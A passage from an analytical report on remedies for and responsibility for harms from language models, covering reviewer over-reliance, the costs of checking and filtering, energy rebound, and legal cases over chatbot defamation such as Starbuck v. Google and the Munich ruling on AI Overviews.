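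## Choosing remedies, and how one remedy affects other harms

The obvious remedy for a harm is to change what it depends on, whether that is the model's output or how people use it. Li and colleagues reason roughly this way. Because most of the incidents they counted involved a failure of use, they want non-technical measures such as public disclosure and education to take priority.

This reasoning is more useful for ruling out remedies than for choosing among the rest. An output filter can stop a chatbot from reproducing a blogger's posts, but the developer has still taken them without asking. Labelling the councillor's profile as machine-written doesn't correct the false claim of a conviction. Fraud with a generated letter depends on use, but educating users won't stop the fraudster. A remedy for one kind of harm can also make another kind worse.

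### When better output makes reviewers less careful

The best-known evidence that better software can lead to worse checking is an older field experiment that didn't involve a language model. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. Some worked without software. One group got recommendations from software they knew was about 85 per cent accurate, and another from software they knew was about 75 per cent accurate. Recruiters with the better software spent less time on each application and made less accurate judgements when scored on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account. On a simple count of right and wrong decisions, the gap between these two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did better than the recruiters who had no software.

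People also accept wrong answers from chatbots. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which some of the more than 1,300 participants could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning puzzles. The researchers had secretly made the chatbot answer some puzzles wrongly. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without the chatbot got about 46 per cent right. People with access to it got 71 per cent right when its answer was correct and about 31 per cent when it was wrong. In the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time.

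These figures imply that access to the chatbot raises average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time and people keep using it in the same way. Current models easily exceed that threshold on most questions. Over-reliance is therefore a weak argument for taking the chatbot away, although the higher average doesn't help someone harmed by a wrong answer.

Training people to be critical of AI output may not be enough to protect them from its errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output, and all could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3 per cent,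 compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted the chatbot. Every physician had access to advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The course may also have helped somewhat, since the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

Other experiments are more encouraging. A court can rule against a defendant who never responds to a claim, but someone must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people doing this work caught most of an AI assistant's wrong recommendations and gained more from its correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones.

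People can also rely on AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements as true or false after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. But they still put too much faith in what they had found out for themselves, and when the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

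In a second stage, showing people the AI's estimates reduced their effort by 9 to 11 per cent but still raised their accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent. The most accurate arrangement, at 74.9 per cent, let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, people would still do better on 13.9 per cent of statements, but by so little that leaving everything to the AI would be about as accurate. Their measure counts every error equally, so it is less suitable for a newspaper, where an editor would much rather leave out a true conviction than print a false one.

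### How much checking is worthwhile

Some loss of care is reasonable, because checking takes time and a better model leaves fewer errors to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible worker should spend on a draft. Suppose the draft contains an error with probability $q$, and a worker who looks for an error that is there takes $\kappa$ minutes on average to find it. The chance of still having missed it after $V$ minutes is $e^{-V/\kappa}$. An error costs $R$ minutes to repair if the worker finds it and $c$ minutes to deal with later if not. The worker should stop when one more minute of checking would save less than a minute on average, which happens when

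$$q\,e^{-V/\kappa} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

The left side is the chance that a draft goes out with an error in it. The right side doesn't contain $q$, so this chance doesn't depend on how good the model is, unless the model is so good that checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it counts as a loss of 600, so about 0.85 per cent of drafts go out wrong. If a better model cuts the share of faulty drafts from 10 per cent to 2, the worker should check each draft for about 4 minutes instead of 12, and readers will see as many errors as before.

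This assumes that the worker counts all the harm from a missed error, but a newspaper may count only its own share. If the paper spends 60 minutes on corrections and apologies after reporting a false conviction, and the councillor bears the rest of the harm, the same formula gives a threshold of 10 per cent. The paper would then have no reason of its own to check drafts unless more than one in ten was faulty.

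Workers who overestimate a model will check its work too little, even by their own standards. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking company figures in AI-written briefs. When the reviewer's instructions gave the drafting model's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, instead of none. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it matters to operators who have one model check another's work.

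Another remedy that follows from the formula is to make errors quicker to find, so that fewer get through. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with different kinds of AI help. Showing them only the evidence the AI had gathered, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on questions the AI got right and did not lower it on those the AI got wrong. Adding more generated text can let more errors through. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who saw an AI explanation of an answer accepted more answers and missed more errors than people who had only the source document.

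Warnings can direct people's attention to an AI's errors, and making corrections easy can help people fix them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw how uncertain the AI was about its output reported searching the internet for 51 per cent of its wrong answers and 40 per cent of its correct ones. Without that signal, participants checked wrong answers no more than correct ones. *Bias in the Loop* reports that people corrected fewer AI errors when they also had to type in the right value. A provider that wants editors to catch false claims that someone was convicted of a crime could therefore put a link to the court record beside each claim and make the claim easy to delete.

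Someone has to check a model's output, and often nobody counts the time this takes. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, nearly all of whom used language models. Many kept using tools they distrusted because giving them up meant falling behind colleagues, and they checked the output themselves. A provider that leaves checking to its users saves money partly because they do the work instead.

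### Side effects of filters and licences

A filter can protect users but harm the people who label examples for it, as the annotators' symptoms of trauma show. Existing labels can train many filters, so the harm per user protected may be small, but reusing labels does little to reduce the harm to each annotator.

Filters also block legitimate requests, and the rarer dangerous requests are, the more legitimate ones a filter blocks for each dangerous one it catches. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests while wrongly blocking 0.1 per cent of the others. It will block about ten legitimate requests for every dangerous one. Blocking that many is probably justified to keep a nerve agent recipe from a poisoner, especially if the legitimate users get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, but it is not justified to prevent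 a rude joke.

Filters miss some harms because no single piece of forbidden text causes them. Chen and colleagues note that filters for personal data reduce direct leaks but can't prevent a model from inferring things about a person. A filter might remove a councillor's address but leave enough detail about her street, her school run and her dog for a reader to find the house.

Licensing training data addresses consent and payment, but it may favour the richest developers. Suppose a large collection of books and news costs $50 million a year to license. A provider with 500 million users pays 10 cents per user, while one with a million users pays $50. Chen and colleagues cite warnings that the cost of computing already concentrates development in a handful of companies. Fixed licence fees would add to this concentration. A smaller developer could train on public-domain text instead, but its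 model would have less information about recent events and might make more mistakes.

Fees set as a share of revenue would largely avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues report that legal scholars are debating collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses many people's work at once, as music societies do. This could include bloggers who would never get their own deal. But a blogger who objects to the training, whatever the fee, would still need a way to refuse.

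### Whether efficiency saves energy

Making models more efficient is the obvious way to reduce their energy use. The main objection is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something when it gets cheaper. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) cites the original example, the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient engines had increased coal consumption by making coal power attractive for more purposes.

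Economists measure rebound as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which a 5 per cent improvement in energy efficiency led to a 50 per cent rebound in the long run, so energy use fell by 2.5 per cent. One estimate of the rebound in Spain was 87 per cent. When rebound exceeds 100 per cent, energy use rises, as it did in Jevons's example of coal.

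For AI, suppose that the price of a request falls in proportion to the energy $e$ it needs, and that a 1 per cent fall in price increases the number of requests by about $\eta$ per cent. Total energy use is then proportional to

$$e^{\,1-\eta},$$

where $e$ is the energy per request, not the mathematical constant. Efficiency raises total energy use only if $\eta$ is greater than 1.

One estimate is far below that. *State of AI* (2026) compared the prices and usage of models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Models that cost 10 per cent less were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more, which makes $\eta$ about 0.06. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency would increase use by about 15 per cent and cut energy use by almost 90 per cent. But the comparison is between different models, and people pay more for better ones, which hides some of the effect of price.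 It also can't measure what happens when every model gets cheaper and new uses become affordable.

The growth in AI use looks much more like the growth in coal use that Jevons described. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, more than 13,000 times as much. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) argues that AI use is growing far faster than efficiency is improving.

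Rebound can't explain all of this growth. Models also became more capable, agents began to use many more tokens per task, and some of OpenRouter's customers presumably used to buy their tokens elsewhere. Measuring the rebound would require knowing how much use would have grown at constant prices. Data centres in general pose the same difficulty. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that their workload rose by 340 per cent while their energy use rose by 20 to 70 per cent. Each unit of work therefore took at least 60 per cent less energy, but nobody knows how much of the extra work was done only because it became cheaper.

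Efficiency gains have not stopped AI's energy use from rising, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused the rise. The rebound probably varies between tasks. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using AI for evaluation, warns against treating Jevons's observation as a law and points out that the total cost of a usable result is what matters. If an editor spends twenty minutes checking each profile, cheaper generation won't lead the newspaper to publish many more. An agent whose work nobody reads has no such limit, so dropping human review to save time could also increase energy use.

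Errors can rebound in the same way. If the news site's model makes half as many errors per article and the site responds by publishing twice as many articles, it will print as many false accusations as before.

### Improving the output, the use, or both

When the output and its use are joint causes of a harm, the choice between improving one or the other depends on what each improvement costs per harm prevented. Suppose that the better model would cost the news site an extra $1,500 per batch of articles, and better review an extra $6,000:

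| Change | Extra cost | False accusations prevented | Cost of preventing each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | $1,500 | 10 | $150 |
| Better review alone | $6,000 | 15 | $400 |
| Better review, once the site has the better model | $6,000 | 7.5 | $800 |

The site should start with the better model. It should then improve review as well if a false accusation does more than $800 worth of damage, including the damage to the person accused, which it almost certainly does. The $400 figure doesn't apply to this second decision because the better model will already have prevented half of what the reviewers would have caught.

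A similar comparison can show whether to use a model at all. In an example from Lijo, an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks. Dividing 18 by 0.03 gives 600, so the tool is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to correct.

These calculations can be wrong even if the reviewers work just as hard. Suppose that 50 of the site's 100 false accusations are obvious and 50 are plausible, and that reviewers catch all of the obvious ones and 60 per cent of the plausible ones, so the site publishes 20. If the better model removes only the obvious errors, it halves the error rate, but the site still publishes 20 false accusations. To find out how much a new model helps, the site could measure how many errors remain after review, or plant realistic false claims in some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

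Doing both also protects against the failure of either. If 1 per cent of articles contain a false accusation and reviewers miss one in five, 0.2 per cent of articles are published with one. Adding a second, independent check that also misses one in five would reduce this to 0.04 per cent. But checks are often not independent. If a false rumour about the councillor is widespread online, it may have misled the model and may also mislead a reviewer who searches her name, or a second model trained on much the same text. A reviewer who looks at the court register is less likely to repeat the mistake.

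Using both remedies is most justified when the harm is serious and hard to undo, such as a wrong drug dose or an email to every subscriber. One check is enough for a clumsy headline that an editor can fix in a minute. Cost also matters less when only one remedy is feasible, for example when a chatbot replies to someone in despair and only the provider can make the reply safer.

The main remedies, with who can apply them and what else they tend to do, are:

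| Class of harm | Remedy | Who can apply it | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-dependent | More accurate models, or models that decline when unsure | Provider | Reviewers may check less; users get fewer answers |
| Output-dependent | Output filters | Provider, and operators with their own filters | Block some legitimate requests; expose annotators to distressing text |
| Usage-dependent | Checking before publication | Operator | Takes time; may become less careful as errors get rarer |
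| Usage-dependent | Disclosure that a machine wrote the text | Operator | Lowers trust in those who disclose honestly |
| Usage-dependent | Limits on what an agent can do without approval | Operator and provider | Slows the work; people may approve actions without reading them |
| Always-present | Licences for training text | Developer | Fixed fees favour rich developers |
| Always-present | Better pay for annotators and less exposure to distressing text | Developer and its contractors | Raises costs; less exposure may leave fewer examples for training filters |
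| Always-present | Less energy per request | Developer and data-centre owner | Lower prices may increase use |

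## Who is responsible for each kind of harm

If a provider can make a model more accurate and an editor can check what it writes, it seems natural to blame the provider for a harmful output and the editor for a careless use of it. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

1. The trigger is the condition whose change would have prevented the harm.
2. Whoever controlled the trigger could have prevented the harm.
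3. Whoever could have prevented a foreseeable harm at reasonable cost is responsible for it.

It would follow that providers answer for output-dependent harms and operators for usage-dependent ones. Developers would answer for the always-present problems they could have avoided, such as taking a blogger's posts without asking, and society would have to deal with the rest.

The first premise is only a definition. A harm with joint causes has more than one trigger, so the argument implies that both the provider and the newspaper are responsible for the damage to the councillor's reputation. That is probably right, but it doesn't settle how much each should pay. The other two premises are easier to doubt.

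### When several people share control

A provider doesn't control an output as directly as an editor controls a headline. The model produced the word "convicted" in the councillor's profile by chance, and nobody at the provider chose it or had heard of her. The editor also had some control over the output. Had the editor pasted the councillor's official biography into the request, the model would probably have drawn on that instead of guessing.

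*LAAF* divides control among four groups. Providers supply the model's weights and decide when to release them. Integrators build products around the model, deployers decide how people will use those products at work, and overseers supervise the result. In the councillor's case, the provider may have trained a model that gives an answer even when its confidence is low, a software company may have sold the newspaper a writing tool without a search function, and the publisher may have left one editor to read forty articles a day. Each of the three can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the other two.

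When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone who seems responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. But pointing to the others is a poor defence if every contribution was necessary, because each person could then have prevented the harm alone. Two people can both be fully to blame for the same harm, although their shares of the compensation must add up to 100 per cent. Many legal systems let a victim claim the full amount from any one of those who caused the harm and leave them to settle the shares among themselves.

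The second premise fails when no one acting alone could have prevented the harm, as with the flood of generated bug reports that curl received. It is also hard to apply when nobody knows who did what. *LAAF* reports that organisations routinely deploy language models without naming anyone responsible for the results or recording how the system produced a particular output. Without a record of the prompt and any web pages the system fetched, the councillor can't tell whether the false conviction came from the model's weights, an unreliable page or something the editor typed.

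### The responsibility gap

A provider that has measured its model's error rate can foresee that some profiles will contain false accusations, but not which ones. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this kind of unpredictability in machines that learn creates a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. The makers of a learning machine can't fully predict its behaviour, so he argued that such machines will cause some harms for which we can't fairly blame anyone.

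*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) summarises a common reply to the idea of a responsibility gap, which is that existing moral and legal standards can trace responsibility back to the people who design and control the system. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose is responsible if it bites, even if they didn't know whom it would bite. Peter Königs (2022) asked those who believe in the gap to explain more clearly when it occurs and why it would be so bad. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024) pointed out that people often have limited knowledge of and control over their own behaviour too, and we still hold them responsible.

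The example of the dog fits a company that releases a chatbot knowing that it invents facts about people.

 

The third premise leaves a different gap, because it requires only precautions of reasonable cost. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for this in 1947. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm:

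$$B < P \times L.$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a false accusation does $20,000 of damage and a check that would catch it costs $8. If one profile in 100 contains a false accusation, skipping the check causes $200 of expected damage, so the editor should check. If a better model reduces the rate to one in 10,000, the expected damage is only $2, and by this standard she doesn't need to. The paper will still eventually publish a false accusation, even though nobody was careless by this standard.

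This gap matters more as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that nobody could reasonably have been expected to catch. Someone could still owe compensation because of their role or profit, even when blaming them would be unfair. An employer usually has to pay for harm caused by an employee's careless driving at work, however well it chose and trained the driver, because the employee was working for its benefit. Similarly, a company that earns money from 10,000 profiles can spread the cost of one false accusation across all of them, while the victim would have to bear it alone.

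### Credit and blame

People can deserve blame for a bad result merely because they were careless. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that people deserve credit for a good result only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice. A language model removes much of the effort, but its users can still easily be careless. An editor who publishes a generated profile without reading it deserves blame if it is false, but hardly any praise if it is excellent.

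The asymmetry is smaller for someone who uses a model carefully. An editor who checks every claim in the profile deserves credit for its accuracy, though not for its prose. But people rarely build a reputation by checking. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps", in which people who supervise models take the blame for failures but produce little they can claim as their own. A newspaper that wants careful checking may therefore have to reward it, because readers won't notice the errors an editor removed.

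Their argument is mainly about users. Developers put a lot of effort and skill into their models, so they have a better claim than users to credit for good outputs, but it would be odd to accept that credit and refuse any blame for bad ones. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects examples of companies that came close to doing this. Microsoft compared its Bing chatbot to a research assistant but also told people to double-check the facts before acting on its answers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend such disclaimers, which help readers who take them seriously. Courts disagree about how far disclaimers protect the company.

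### Operators and the chatbot as a separate entity

Responsibility is simplest to assign when a company puts a chatbot on its own website. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because its chatbot had misled him about discounts. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. The tribunal also found that the passenger didn't have to check one page of the site against another. The airline hadn't told the tribunal what kind of software it used, but the reasoning would apply equally to a language model.

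It is hard to see how blaming the software could fill the responsibility gap. Monti (2026) gives a philosophical reason in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, drawing on Jürgen Habermas. Someone who makes a statement normally vouches for its truth, its appropriateness and their own sincerity, and others can challenge them on each. Monti argues that a chatbot can't vouch for anything in this way because it has no experience of the world to check its claims against and no social relationships with the people it talks to. In practical terms, a chatbot also has no money to compensate anyone.

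Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan by Delaware officials for a new legal structure giving corporate personhood to firms run autonomously by AI. Such a firm could own assets, and victims could sue it. But unless the law required the firm to hold enough money or insurance, its human owners could use it to avoid paying for the harm it did.

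### Walters, Starbuck and the effect of a complaint

Suing a provider over a false statement has been harder, at least in the United States. ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company. According to the law firm Benesch, the court found that the output had no defamatory meaning, because OpenAI had warned users about mistakes, and that OpenAI lacked the state of mind the law requires.

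Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, thinks the result is hard to dispute on the facts. The statement reached only the journalist, who had seen several warnings and concluded that it was false before acting on it. Walters also couldn't show any damage for which he could recover money. The journalist's check had prevented nearly all the harm, so there was little left for anyone to be responsible for. LTL LED, a Minnesota company, claims a much larger loss and is seeking more than $100 million. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a Google tool allegedly invented a lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general, after which customers cancelled contracts. The case went back to a state court in January 2026.

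The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented claims of sexual assaults and a criminal record. Both sides accept for now that he is a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He has to prove this about the particular people responsible for publishing them, which is a legal form of the problem of many hands. Nobody at Google wrote the statements, and probably nobody there read them before users did.

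Starbuck's best answer is that he had complained before any of the 22 statements. He alerted Google and several of its executives on the social network X in December 2023 and February 2024, and he wrote to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025. In July 2026, the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case, partly because these complaints might show that Google knew about the problem and did nothing (Adams, 2026). A provider already knows that its model makes mistakes. Once someone complains, it also knows that the model makes them about that person, and it can no longer say that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

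The ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable. At this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether a claim could possibly succeed, and Adams hadn't seen the letters to the legal department. She also put off deciding the effect of Google's disclaimers, because she had no evidence of what they said or who saw them. Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weak. He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him and that Google deliberately biased its system against him, but both claims come from Google's own AI, which could have invented them as easily as it invents criminal convictions.

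### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German judges have gone further. When people typed the name of a Munich publisher into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted, an AI Overview (a generated summary above the search results) described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The system had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the pages linked in the summary connected it to them.

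In May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I held Google directly liable for false claims in an AI-generated summary and ordered it to stop making them, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Search engines are normally liable for the content of other people's pages only after somebody reports an obvious violation. The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence how it worked. Google could also have found the mistake by comparing the summary with the linked pages. A similar text appeared eight days after the publisher complained.

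Google objected that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a statement's author remains liable even if readers could find out that it is false, just as a newspaper can be liable for a misleading front page that the article inside corrects. They added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. A reader's check would have prevented the harm here too, so the failure to check was a joint cause. But the law doesn't have to treat every such failure as a breach of duty, and most people looking up a company have no professional obligation to check what they read.

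By the time of the ruling, Google's system had started to produce a summary that distinguished the publisher from the company it had been confused with. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reports that the court didn't think this was enough, because the AI might generate similar claims again at any time. The Munich court thus kept Google under a court order because of the same unpredictability that Matthias saw as a reason to excuse the makers of learning machines.

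The judges also worried that some victims might have no one to sue. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, since they had never made the claim. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim whose case needed closer investigation might not be able to sue Google either. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling and quote the court's description of the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On that view, Google's liability rests on its role and profit as well as its control. Google has said it will appeal, according to ASIS International.

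Control alone can't explain how German courts treat these summaries. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court considered AI Overviews that showed people where to buy cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. Google controlled the software just as fully, but the court held that Google hadn't used the trade marks itself. SKW Schwarz point out that the Berlin summaries largely repeated the search results, while the Munich summary added new claims. The cases also involved different areas of law, so they don't necessarily conflict.

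### When a newspaper publishes the chatbot's claim

In all these cases, the defendant ran the system that showed the text to the public or a customer. None of the cases settles how a court should divide responsibility between a provider and a separate newspaper that publishes the provider's output.

*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) discusses a case much closer to the councillor's. The website The Enlightened Mindset quoted Reuben Binns on whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. Binns had never spoken to the site, which also got his university wrong. Binns and Edwards assume for the sake of argument that ChatGPT wrote the quotation. Under English law, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its original author, so Binns might be able to sue both the website and OpenAI.

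The website is the obvious defendant, but its owners are hard to identify and may have no money. Winning against it also wouldn't stop ChatGPT from inventing the same quotation for somebody else. These are reasons to sue OpenAI instead, but they don't show that it was more to blame. Because English libel law doesn't generally require intent, OpenAI couldn't rely on the state-of-mind defence that helped it against Walters.

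OpenAI might argue that no human had reviewed the text. That argument worked for Google in 2009, when an English judge held that it hadn't published the automated snippets in its search results. Binns and Edwards doubt that it would work today, because companies carefully design and tune language models for commercial purposes. They also think that the laws protecting online platforms from liability for their users' posts fit these models badly. The false statement comes from the provider's system, even though a user supplies the prompt.

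### Duties before anyone is harmed

Defamation law protects only people whom a statement identifies. If a chatbot gives millions of students a slightly distorted account of a war, no particular person can sue. Wachter and colleagues call such subtle errors and oversimplifications "careless speech", and worry that they will gradually damage science, education and public debate. They found that EU law's existing duties to tell the truth are limited and mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. They propose a new legal duty requiring providers to reduce careless speech, represent a wider range of sources, and decide through open, democratic processes how to align their models with the truth.

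This duty would suit harms that depend on many outputs together, because it concerns how a provider builds its model rather than any single sentence. It would be hard to enforce, however. A regulator could measure how often a model invents references, but would have much more trouble deciding whether an account of a war was balanced. A government might use the power to judge balance to favour its own version, and a democratic process wouldn't necessarily protect a true but unpopular view.

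Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes special laws for new technologies in general. He argues that legislators can't predict how AI will develop and that large companies tend to shape the rules in their own favour, so it is better to let judges apply existing principles case by case. The Munich ruling partly supports him, since the judges needed no new AI law to help the publisher. But judges can rule only when someone brings a claim, and careless speech may never lead anyone to bring one.

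The EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties. For high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, providers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties apply whether or not anyone has been harmed, and the logs should make it easier to find out who controlled what. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

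The Act does little for the victim of a false statement. As the Munich judges noted, it lets a victim complain to a supervisory authority but leaves compensation to other laws. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless. The directive could help someone injured by following a chatbot's wrong drug dose, but it doesn't cover damage to reputation, so the councillor would still need defamation law.

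### Structural injustice

Always-present problems need at least two accounts of responsibility. When a developer takes a blogger's posts without asking, an identifiable company has made an identifiable decision, so the three-premise argument works well enough. The argument works badly when a student can't prove that she wrote her own essay. Her problem arises because millions of people use good language models, mostly for innocent purposes, and none of them could have prevented it alone.

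The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of such cases, most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because the building is being redeveloped. She can't afford anything near her work, and the one suitable flat requires a deposit she doesn't have. The developer, the landlords and the letting agent all follow the law and may treat her decently, but she still faces homelessness. Young called this structural injustice, in which many people's ordinary actions combine to put others at risk of deprivation or domination.

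Young distinguished two kinds of responsibility. Under the liability model, we look back, find the person who did wrong and separate them from everyone else. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, usually by acting together. This doesn't make them guilty. How much each should do depends on their power over the process, how much they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others.

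Young applied this model to sweatshops that make clothes, and underpaid annotators are in a similar position to the workers there. The developers have the most power, because they can pay contractors more and refuse to hire those who mistreat workers. Users benefit from the annotators' work but have little influence individually. Annotators have the strongest interest in change, though they may risk their jobs by demanding it. In the student's case, the university has the most power, because it decides how to examine her and how much proof it needs before accusing anyone of cheating.

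Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that responsibility can't remain free of guilt forever. If someone has a duty to help change an unjust process and does nothing for years, we can reasonably blame them. This seems right, and it matters most for those with power. For example, a developer that learned years ago that graphic material was traumatising its annotators can't keep describing the problem as something to fix later.

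### Whether one user shares the blame

Bowman argues that an individual doesn't add to the AI industry's harms just by using a model. The industry runs mainly on investors' money, so one subscription adds nothing to its power, and even a worldwide boycott wouldn't reduce that power. In Bowman's laboratory, though, someone who can't explain or justify a line of their work has failed, whatever software produced it.

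The claim about a worldwide boycott is hard to accept, because investors are paying for data centres in the expectation that people will use them. The claim about a single subscriber is more plausible, but the philosopher Shelly Kagan has a well-known reply to arguments of this kind. Suppose that a provider builds a new block of servers for every 100,000 additional subscribers. One more subscriber has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it to build the next block, but that block does as much damage as 100,000 subscribers' worth of computing. On average, then, the subscriber is responsible for

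$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 100{,}000 = 1$$

subscriber's worth of damage, exactly as if each person's share were separate.

Mark Budolfson and others have objected that companies don't respond to customers so precisely. A provider with spare capacity, or one that builds according to a five-year forecast, may be much less sensitive to one subscription than this calculation implies. This objection doesn't apply to the small amount of electricity that each request uses. The calculation also can't apply to harm that has already happened. A person who subscribes today didn't cause the developer to take a blogger's posts three years ago, but might slightly increase the demand for the next model.

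Some philosophers think people can be complicit in a harm without making a difference to it. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that each crew could say the city would have burned without them. He argued that the crews shared responsibility because each had intentionally taken part in a joint act. An engineer who helps collect pirated books for training is in a similar position, even if a colleague would otherwise have done the work. Somebody who asks a chatbot to explain a hospital letter is not in that position, because they have no part in the plan to collect books and may not know about it. Someone who pays for a model because it imitates a particular novelist, knowing that she objected to the training, is much closer to being complicit.

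Large customers have fewer excuses than individuals. A university that buys 40,000 subscriptions has staff whose job is to ask where the training text came from and how much the annotators earn. It can choose another supplier if the answers are poor, and its decision is far more likely than an individual's to affect what a provider does. A student who depends on the university's chatbot can't negotiate with the provider, but she can ask the university to do so.
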